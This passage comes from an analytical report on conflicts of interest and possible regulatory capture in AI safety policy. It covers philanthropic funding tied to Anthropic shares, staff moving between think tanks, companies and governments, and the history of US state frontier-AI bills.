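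One critic in the effective altruism movement has suggested that OpenAI may have promoted the Amodeis partly to influence Karnofsky, whose job as a director was to oversee the company. There is no evidence for this motive, and Dario Amodei's research gave OpenAI an obvious reason to promote him. But Karnofsky did have a conflict of interest, even though it was disclosed, because he could have made life difficult for his own family by pressing OpenAI's managers hard.

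Another participant in that discussion asked which regulator OpenAI was supposed to have captured. A charity's director is not a government official, and no public rule was at stake, so the episode does not meet the third test. It matters more because it began a long relationship between the funder and the people who later founded Anthropic.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Moskovitz fell out with the leaders of OpenAI as it became more commercial, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He helped finance Anthropic instead and became an observer on its board.

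### Staff who joined Anthropic

Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, by then married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in early 2025. He led work on the version of its safety framework that Anthropic published in February 2026. He previously ran the largest funder of AI safety research, whose grantees study the rules he now writes, comment on them and sometimes recommend them to governments. Some of those grantees owe their early funding to him. This is a clear channel for cultural capture, and it would exist even if Moskovitz and Tuna had never bought Anthropic shares.

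Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked for years at Open Philanthropy, followed to Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. His move started an argument about the shares that technology companies give employees as part of their pay. A critic said someone in his position should make sure he would not lose a fortune if he concluded that a model was unsafe to train or release.

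Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, though he said he might give them up later, and to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave. His reasons included the good he could do by donating the money and the security it would give him. He also discussed paying safety staff entirely in cash, with the same total value as their colleagues' pay. That would remove most of the financial conflict without making safety jobs less attractive, and it seems the best of the options he considered. Refusing shares voluntarily costs the most scrupulous employees a great deal and doesn't change anyone else's incentives.

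Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their equity to charity, defended holding it on different grounds. The employee expected colleagues with similar priorities to give away far more, and argued that anyone who cared about those causes would therefore want Anthropic to prosper whether or not they owned shares. The employee also considered the opinions of friends and colleagues a bigger source of bias.

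This is a fair defence of one person's decision, but it also strengthens the critics' broader case. If the prospect of other people's donations gives an employee almost as much reason to want Anthropic to succeed as owning shares does, the charities that might receive those donations have a similar reason.

### What is known about the couple's shares

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman told the New York Times that they did this to avoid personally profiting from a sale. Coacci put the stake at $500 million and described the recipient as a "nonprofit vehicle" that would reinvest the returns.

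In September 2026 Kevin Bass posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances (kevinnbass, 2026). He claimed that Good Ventures held the shares, that they had grown in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that they made up most of its portfolio. Neither the $7.7 billion nor the identity of the holder has been confirmed. The New York Times reports only that the stake would be worth billions, and the couple's spokesman declined to name the non-profit. The Good Ventures filings on ProPublica end in June 2024, before the transfer.

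The growth Bass describes is at least plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (October 2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, values 5 per cent of the company at $48.25 billion, based on its last private funding round. That implies a total of $965 billion, nearly 16 times the earlier valuation. A $500 million stake that grew in proportion would be worth about $7.8 billion. If the starting value is right, the true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic sold new shares between the two valuations, which reduced each existing shareholder's percentage of the company.

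If the non-profit is Good Ventures, a private foundation, American law requires it to pay out roughly 5 per cent of its investment assets a year and list its investments on a public tax return. Other kinds of non-profit have more freedom to keep the money and disclose less about what they own in their tax returns. Tuna led several non-profits of both kinds in 2024, including the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, so "a nonprofit" could refer to any of them or to a new one.

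The transfer removed most of the couple's personal financial motive for protecting Anthropic, but it may have tied their charitable budget more closely to the company's success. Neither a think tank's officials nor the regulators who read its advice can find out how much of a grant depends on Anthropic. The couple could resolve this by naming the non-profit and publishing the size of the holding.

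Meta, Facebook's parent company, is another possible conflict of interest for them. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Meta also develops advanced AI and has opposed some of the rules that safety groups support. It is unclear how many Meta shares he still owns. According to Longterm Wiki, Bloomberg stopped counting them in May 2025 because recent filings no longer confirmed his holding.

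### What the November share offering changed

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). As the shares become easier to sell, the couple's non-profit could gradually move into other investments and depend less on Anthropic.

With the offering, a wave of donations from people at Anthropic is also much closer. All seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer estimated that these pledges would come to $37.8 billion, assuming that each co-founder owned 1.8 per cent of a company worth $380 billion. At the later valuation of $965 billion, they would be worth about $96 billion if the co-founders' percentage stakes were unchanged. Even a small fraction of that would exceed all the funding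 AI safety groups now receive.

Other employees have also pledged equity to charity, and Anthropic matches their gifts. It contributes three times as much as early employees give, on up to half their equity, and an equal amount for later employees, on up to a quarter. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company told prospective investors about the resulting cost. Many think tanks rely on a distinction between corporate money and employees' gifts, which the matching blurs. A group that refuses corporate money but accepts an employee's gift could receive a larger sum from the company itself.

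Anthropic has also pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* notes. When the company announced the fund in October, the pledge still needed shareholders' approval, and the company did not say who would run the fund. If the fund supports AI policy work, who manages it will matter a great deal.

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach safety groups. Some donors may prefer other causes, such as malaria nets, and pledges are not always kept. Transformer expects Coefficient and Longview, which already advise rich donors interested in AI safety, to handle much of it. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. If the new donors follow Coefficient's advice, about the same number of people will decide where the field's money goes, even though many more donors will provide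 it.

Anthropic's latest safety framework recommends that developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many of the company's employees belong to the same social circles as potential reviewers and "could be a major source of donations" to them. METR, which evaluates developers' models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has usually been stricter than this. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, does accept money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees.

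### The charge against "independent" groups

Three days after Bass's post, the Washington Examiner, a conservative American news outlet, published an investigation into these connections, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). Crozier argues that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn the public about AI. One of the groups involved is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that trains reporters and publishes Transformer.

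In Bass's more elaborate version of the argument, Anthropic's rising share price funds groups that warn about AI, their warnings create demand for safety evaluators, and both make Anthropic look important and push its shares up again. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and could not be trusted to assess the company.

Some of this is right. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, and Longview has given money to Tarbell, so a think tank's warning and a Tarbell-supported journalist's article about it may share a funder. When a group is described as "independent", readers should at least ask which companies its funders own shares in.

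Money from a company's ally is different from money from the company itself. Tarbell refuses contributions from frontier developers and does not currently accept personal donations from their employees. METR's rules also contradict Bass's claim about the payroll. Neither policy fully covers grants from a foundation whose founders put Anthropic shares into a non-profit, so the policies address the literal accusation better than the underlying worry.

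Two weeks before the Examiner's article, Berger had rejected a similar description. When Smith told him that some people saw Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation", he replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and added that Coefficient did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also mentioned that the OpenAI Foundation had hired one of his colleagues, Jacob Trefethen. This is a reasonable point about personal loyalties, but it doesn't address the shares, and Trefethen went to work on disease prevention, not AI regulation.

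In a similar story, *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, the Washington Examiner pointed out that the leader of the Secure AI Project, Nick Beckstead, and its policy director both used to work at Open Philanthropy. A spokesman for the group, which promotes state AI laws, replied that it supported legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly wanted "responsible guardrails on AI". Public support is a good reason for legislators to consider a bill, but it doesn't show who pays the people promoting it. The group does not disclose its donors.

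Another weakness in Bass's argument is the assumption that fear of AI raises Anthropic's share price. Fear may persuade some investors that the technology is powerful, but it also leads governments to restrict AI, and US officials have already blocked one of Anthropic's most advanced models. An investor who only wanted the shares to rise would be taking a large risk by paying people to alarm regulators.

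Moskovitz's own statements don't fit the theory well either. On the day Anthropic listed, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it. A public quarrel makes quiet coordination less likely, though people who have fallen out can still share a financial interest.

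A week after the Examiner's investigation, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that allies of President Trump were trying to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Some of the accusers therefore have a political motive, and the timing of the accusations calls for some caution, but the grants and job changes they point to are real.

Critics on the other side think Coefficient's grants favour Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful models, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may instead think that protests and calls for a halt are ineffective. If it was already avoiding such groups before Anthropic was founded in 2021, its judgement about tactics is the more likely reason.

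### What a fall in the shares would cost a grantee

An example gives some idea of how strong a grantee's incentive could be. If half of a foundation's assets are shares in one developer, and those shares lose 40 per cent of their value while everything else stays the same, the foundation loses 20 per cent of its assets. If it gives away a constant percentage of its assets each year, its giving also falls by 20 per cent.

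Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024 and had spent $377 million, or 4.8 per cent of that, on charity in the previous year. If half its assets had been Anthropic shares, a 40 per cent fall in their value would have cost it about $1.6 billion and, at the same spending rate, reduced its yearly giving by $75 million to $302 million. Half is an assumption, but the shares would make up roughly that proportion if Bass's unconfirmed figure of $7.7 billion for them were added to the foundation's 2024 assets.

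The table shows what this could mean for a think tank that spends $11.9 million a year, as GovAI did in 2025.

| Assumption about the grant | Yearly loss | Share of the think tank's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of $2.5 million; the foundation cuts everything equally | $0.5 million | 4% |
| The foundation pays 80% of the budget and cuts everything equally | $1.9 million | 16% |
| Grant of $2.5 million; AI safety is a quarter of the foundation's giving and takes the whole cut | $2.0 million | 17% |
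| The foundation keeps its giving steady | None | 0% |

The last row is quite realistic. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Good Ventures' assets fell by 9 per cent while its yearly charitable spending doubled, from $168 million to $344 million. The following year, its assets rose by almost half, but its spending hardly changed. Moskovitz and Tuna can also add their own money, so their decisions matter more than any fixed formula.

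A loss of 16 or 17 per cent might force a think tank with 40 staff to let six or seven people go, but one report is very unlikely to cause such a loss. Suppose a think tank considers recommending a rule that would reduce Anthropic's value by 40 per cent, and that its support would raise the chance of the rule passing by one percentage point. Its expected loss would be 1 per cent of the amounts in the table, or between nothing and about $20,000 a year. It is hard to believe that a director would change an important recommendation to avoid a loss of that size.

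By contrast, a think tank that offends its funder could lose the whole grant. For the group in the first row, that is $2.5 million, five times what it would lose if the shares fell. A think tank therefore has a much stronger incentive to keep its funder happy than to protect the share price, and that incentive would remain even if the couple's non-profit sold all its Anthropic shares. The shares matter more to the funder, which would lose $1.6 billion in this example and strongly influences which think tanks grow.

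The example also leaves out money that grantees hope to receive. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a next wave of safety funding that will come after the AI companies' share offerings. Berger told Smith that Anthropic and OpenAI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, based on a projection that donors would spend a tenth of their new charitable assets each year. If safety groups received 1 per cent of that, they would get $400 million a year, more than Good Ventures spent on all its causes in the year to June 2024. A think tank planning to double its staff has far more to gain from Anthropic's success than the table suggests it could lose, even if it has never taken money from the company.

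## Think-tank staff and alumni inside government

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also paid for people to work inside the US government. Its grants launched the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or two. In Britain, people from the same small field have gone directly into some of the government's most senior AI posts.

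### Horizon's fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists the offices that Politico identified.

| Where fellows worked | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young | Led work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader |
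| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Had just proposed licences for AI developers; his fellow came straight from OpenAI |
| Senate Commerce Committee and House Science Committee | Help to write AI rules |
| Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State | Handle AI in defence, domestic security and diplomacy |

Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest. Critics also feared the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind companies immediately. Lazzaro calls the influence covert. That seems too strong, because Horizon publishes a list of its fellows, although someone who meets a Senate aide has little reason to ask who pays the aide's salary.

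Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts choose the work, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot, who was once an OpenAI contractor for a few months, added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them.

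These safeguards cover instructions from donors, but donors can have influence without giving instructions. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, far less than AI companies pay, and people who worry about AI have an unusually strong reason to accept the lower salary. Congressional offices get a free expert, which groups without a rich donor cannot offer. This resembles the "facilitation" that Bertrand and colleagues describe, in which money gives people a bigger role without changing what they think.

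Horizon depends heavily on one couple's fortune. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, in 2022. Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent organisation. Horizon has had more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 in 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*.

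Blumenthal did not need the fellow in his office to learn that OpenAI wanted licences, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly asked for them at a hearing the senator chaired in May 2023. This weakens what looks like the best case for critics who think safety rules keep out smaller rivals. A licence is the kind of barrier Stigler described, but Congress did not adopt the plan.

In a more recent case, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, which would help American developers at some cost to the chipmaker Nvidia. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so the fellow's role, if any, is not publicly known. By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed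 nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. This range suggests that Horizon does not choose fellows to promote a single policy.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects that the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress". This conflates a foundation with the industry its donors have invested in, but he is right that a donor with a stake in a law should not pay the people who help write it, even if everyone means well.

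Other organizations paid government staff before AI safety groups did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Schmidt had invested heavily in AI companies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay people on loan to the government. Congress intended the law to let agencies borrow specialists they could not afford to hire.

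### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, a large research institute that does much of its work for the US government, helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Section 4 of the order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to develop safety standards, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government.

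Politico reported that December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the executive order's fourth section. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a letter from Republican senator Ted Cruz to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) also quotes RAND's reply that it exists to do research and share it. Shortly before the order appeared, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action".

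Cruz adds that the order contains all six recommendations that a senior RAND official made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The match is weak evidence on its own, because RAND may already have been helping with the order by then. Together with the drafts, though, it leaves little doubt that RAND influenced the text.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. It gave another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose, which makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy ordered a particular piece of work, but also shows how much it trusted him. It had previously supplied almost all the funding for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank he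 founded.

Matheny was also one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and he sat on a Horizon board. Critics accuse RAND of being a channel for regulatory capture, but some of the best research on the subject also comes from there. Wei, who conducted the interviews on regulatory capture, was a RAND fellow too.

There is much less evidence that the ties changed RAND's advice. Matheny had worked on the risks of new technologies for years, and Open Philanthropy cited his record as its reason for the gifts. The money probably let RAND do more of what he already wanted.

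Cruz argues that the order protected "powerful and established AI companies". However, the order required reports, not licences, and the reporting duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few start-ups could afford such a training run, so few would have had anything to report. Much of Cruz's letter concerns alleged censorship of social media, and he wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. The ties he lists are mostly accurate, but he does not show that the order served those companies at the public's expense.

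President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so any advantage it gave large developers lasted less than 15 months. Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it, and had suggested that Congress consider permanent legislation.

An earlier secondment began when Matheny, then working in the Biden White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his work. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. He said he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President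 Biden and the senior White House staff".

### Paul Christiano and the American institute

The executive order gave NIST a large amount of technical work, and NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute to do it. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

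The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, one of whom said the agency had rushed the hiring. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly chose Christiano. The employees objected mainly to his association with effective altruism and with longtermism, a view that gives great moral weight to the distant future. They feared it would damage NIST's reputation for objective measurement.

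The employees objected mostly to Christiano's beliefs, not to a financial interest. Every expert has beliefs, and it would be unfair to disqualify someone for thinking AI is dangerous. But a head of safety decides which dangers to measure first, so the employees had reason to care about his priorities.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, defended the choice. The order required the institute to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that. He also said it would be a shame to lose NIST's best scientists over one appointment. His defence is persuasive, though slightly circular, because RAND had helped write the section of the order that set those priorities, which then favoured a candidate from the same circles.

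Raimondo confirmed Christiano as head of AI safety that April in the US Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Appointing one person from the safety movement did not make the institute part of that movement, and the other appointees included Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist known for criticising the power of large philanthropists.

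In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that NIST was planning research grants, including one that might go to RAND, without announcing a competition. At least one of the fellows in Politico's article worked for that committee, which evidently did not stop it from challenging a possible grant to an institution that shared the fellows' funder.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Most of Biden's senior AI officials have since gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the industry, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*.

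### Ian Hogarth's shares

Britain's AI Security Institute began in June 2023 as a government taskforce. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor with shares in several of the companies it would study. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building large models or tools to make those models safe.

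*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records that he sold his shares in Anthropic, in the safety company Conjecture and in Lakera, which makes security software for AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, the London AI company in which Tallinn had invested, although officials did not consider it part of the taskforce's subject. He arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI, which, like the first three companies, was within that subject.

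The department fixed the sale price at the shares' value when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. This was a sacrifice for an Anthropic investor, as the company is now worth more than a trillion dollars. Fixing the price is also a much stronger remedy than disclosure, because it removes the financial motive.

The arrangement had gaps. Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, and could keep passive interests in investment funds. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within the institute's scope and not to share confidential information. Outsiders could not easily check whether he was sharing such information, and an investor can learn a lot about where AI is heading without sharing any.

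Hogarth was one of four witnesses when the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry into large language models in September 2023. The committee's *Large language models* (2023) lists the other three as the head of the Alan Turing Institute, a Cambridge professor whose chair is named after DeepMind, and the head of public policy at Stability AI. The selection was reasonable, because it was difficult in 2023 to find four people who understood the subject and had no connection with a company.

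### From GovAI to Downing Street

Jade Leung co-founded GovAI and led its research and partnerships, according to GovAI's page on her. She then advised OpenAI and became its governance lead in June 2022, according to BusinessCloud. In 2023 she was a main author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, and that October she became chief technology officer of what is now the AI Security Institute.

In August 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, dividing her time between the two jobs. She reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would stay on as the institute's vice-chair and advise a government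 AI taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

GovAI continued to list her as an affiliate while she held these government jobs. The title carries no formal power, but GovAI was advising the British government on frontier AI at the time and its fellows were taking jobs at her institute. An official in that position would do better to give up the affiliation. Keeping it makes a think tank's advice look closer to government than it should, and the official loses nothing by giving it up.

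Britain hires from this pool because few other people understand frontier models. Civil service pay is well below what developers offer. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite this gap.

Cultural capture could occur even if nobody is paid. Suppose a team at the institute finds a weakness in a model a week before its release. One member used to work with the developer's safety staff, likes them and believes their promise to fix it. The team tells the company privately and does not press for a delay. That may well be the right decision, and knowing the company can also help someone recognise an evasive answer. But someone without those ties might have insisted on seeing the fix first, and over many such decisions the institute could come to accept the industry's habits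 as the standard.

The institute's directors have had more varied backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as Transformer's *Exclusive: UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a longstanding government adviser who founded a consumer start-up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

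### What the institute gets from developers

The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so taxpayers fund its work, but developers contribute to some of the research it organises. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a grant programme for outside researchers that the institute launched in July 2025. Amazon's contribution includes computing credits. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

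Access to unreleased models matters far more than any of this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to demand access and depends on the companies' goodwill. A company that disliked a report could stop cooperating, so the institute would have a reason to be tactful even if none of its staff had ties to developers.

Britain has no law that compels access, which suits the companies, so this gap is the most likely candidate for the third test, a bad outcome for the public. But it is hard to blame GovAI's alumni for it, because GovAI's researchers have proposed a new British regulator for advanced AI, and an official who had absorbed the think tank's views would presumably want one too.

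The institute's published work gives some evidence of independence. In May 2024 it reported that basic tricks could defeat the safeguards of every model it had tested. The finding was embarrassing for the industry, but less so for any one company because the institute did not name the models. It has also found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, though developers may welcome this as free testing.

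A recent study of models' hacking ability is harder to classify. The institute found that the leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The shrinking lead is unwelcome news for companies that sell closed models, but they could use the same result to argue for restrictions on open competitors.

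### Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic

The clearest recent conflict of interest in Britain involved Matt Clifford, who came from the technology industry and preceded Leung as the prime minister's adviser. In 2026 he accepted a senior job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious science, much of it related to AI.

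Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September. She described Matt Clifford's Anthropic job as a global lobbying role and asked whether some conflicts of interest are too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford resigned as ARIA chair three days later, saying he did not want his new job to become a distraction, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

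The government had already assessed the conflict between Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic and his role as ARIA chair, and had approved controls. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* adds that ARIA was a customer of Anthropic, although Anthropic said Clifford had no part in their dealings. Recusal works when a conflict affects a few decisions, but it was unlikely to work for the chair of an agency whose whole portfolio could interest his employer.

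### Rules for officials and for fellows

A criminal law bars officials in US agencies, including fellows on loan under the 1970 act, from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. Under a separate regulation, new officials are to stand aside, normally for a year, from cases that directly involve a recent employer. A general rule for a whole industry does not usually count as such a case, so a researcher who left OpenAI last month and sold any shares in it could help write reporting duties for every developer.

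Neither rule normally covers an employer's donors. A Horizon fellow at an agency therefore has no general duty to recuse themselves from a decision affecting Anthropic just because Horizon's funders have put Anthropic shares into a non-profit.

Fellows in Congress face fewer restrictions because the criminal law does not apply there. Senate rules do require outsiders who work there full-time for more than 90 days to accept the chamber's code of conduct in writing. Under that code, former staff who become lobbyists may not lobby the member or committee they worked for until a year after they leave. A one-year ban on lobbying anyone in the Senate applies only to those paid at least three-quarters of a member's salary, or $130,500. Horizon's standard pay in 2023 was well below that.

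British civil servants must declare relevant interests, and the most senior may need approval for new jobs for two years after they leave. As chair, Hogarth came under a separate code for board members of public bodies, which also covers the interests of close family. His promise to sell shares came from an agreement with his department, so another chair could negotiate weaker terms.

None of these rules apply to think-tank staff who advise from outside government, such as the RAND employees who sent drafts to the White House. These advisers can influence a text more than a junior official who has to declare every shareholding. Governments could require anyone who supplies draft rules to name their employer's main donors and those donors' large holdings in affected companies. Under such a requirement, RAND would have had to put a short note about Open Philanthropy and Anthropic at the top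 of its draft in 2023.

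## American AI safety bills and election money

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI, so state legislators have tried to write their own. Their bills are a useful test of the charge of regulatory capture because safety groups and developers had to take public positions on the same clauses, and the final text shows which side prevailed where they disagreed.

### Four bills and who wanted them

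State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027.

| Bill | Who has the full duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, assess it before release, hold it back if the risk is unreasonable, hire an outside auditor |
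| SB 53 (in force) | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to SB 53's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

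The details of the California bills come from an analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

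The next table leaves out Illinois, where the final law came last and owed much to the other states' arguments.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice sponsored it | Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it | Encode supported it |
| Anthropic | Refused to support the original, cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed it | Criticised the first version, welcomed the final law |
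| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Welcomed the final law |
| Google and Meta | Both objected | A trade association that represents both asked for changes | No prominent public role |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, opposed it | Andreessen Horowitz criticised state-by-state rules | The firm's founders financed a campaign against Bores |

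Safety groups and developers wanted different things in 2024. ThePrint reported that Meta thought SB 1047 would make California unfavourable to AI development, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI. By contrast, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it had no licensing regime.

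### What Anthropic asked California to change

Anthropic's position was between the two. In July 2024, it told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written and would promise its support only if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed (Anthropic, 2024).

Anthropic mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement". The original bill required a developer's safety protocol to meet certain standards and let the state sue over an inadequate one before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic proposed that each developer write and publish its own protocol. The state would check only that the protocol existed and that the company was honest about following it. If a protocol that fell short of best practice contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

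The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. It said an agency that had never built frontier models could easily require the wrong things. This is a serious argument, but liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Anyone who expects disasters on that scale has good reason to want the state to act beforehand.

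| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state agency | Dropped, though another agency took some of its powers | No such agency |
| Greatly limit lawsuits before any harm | Narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework |
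| Count the quality of a company's protocol when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Included | Not included |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Not addressed | 15 days |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Not addressed | Contractors left out |
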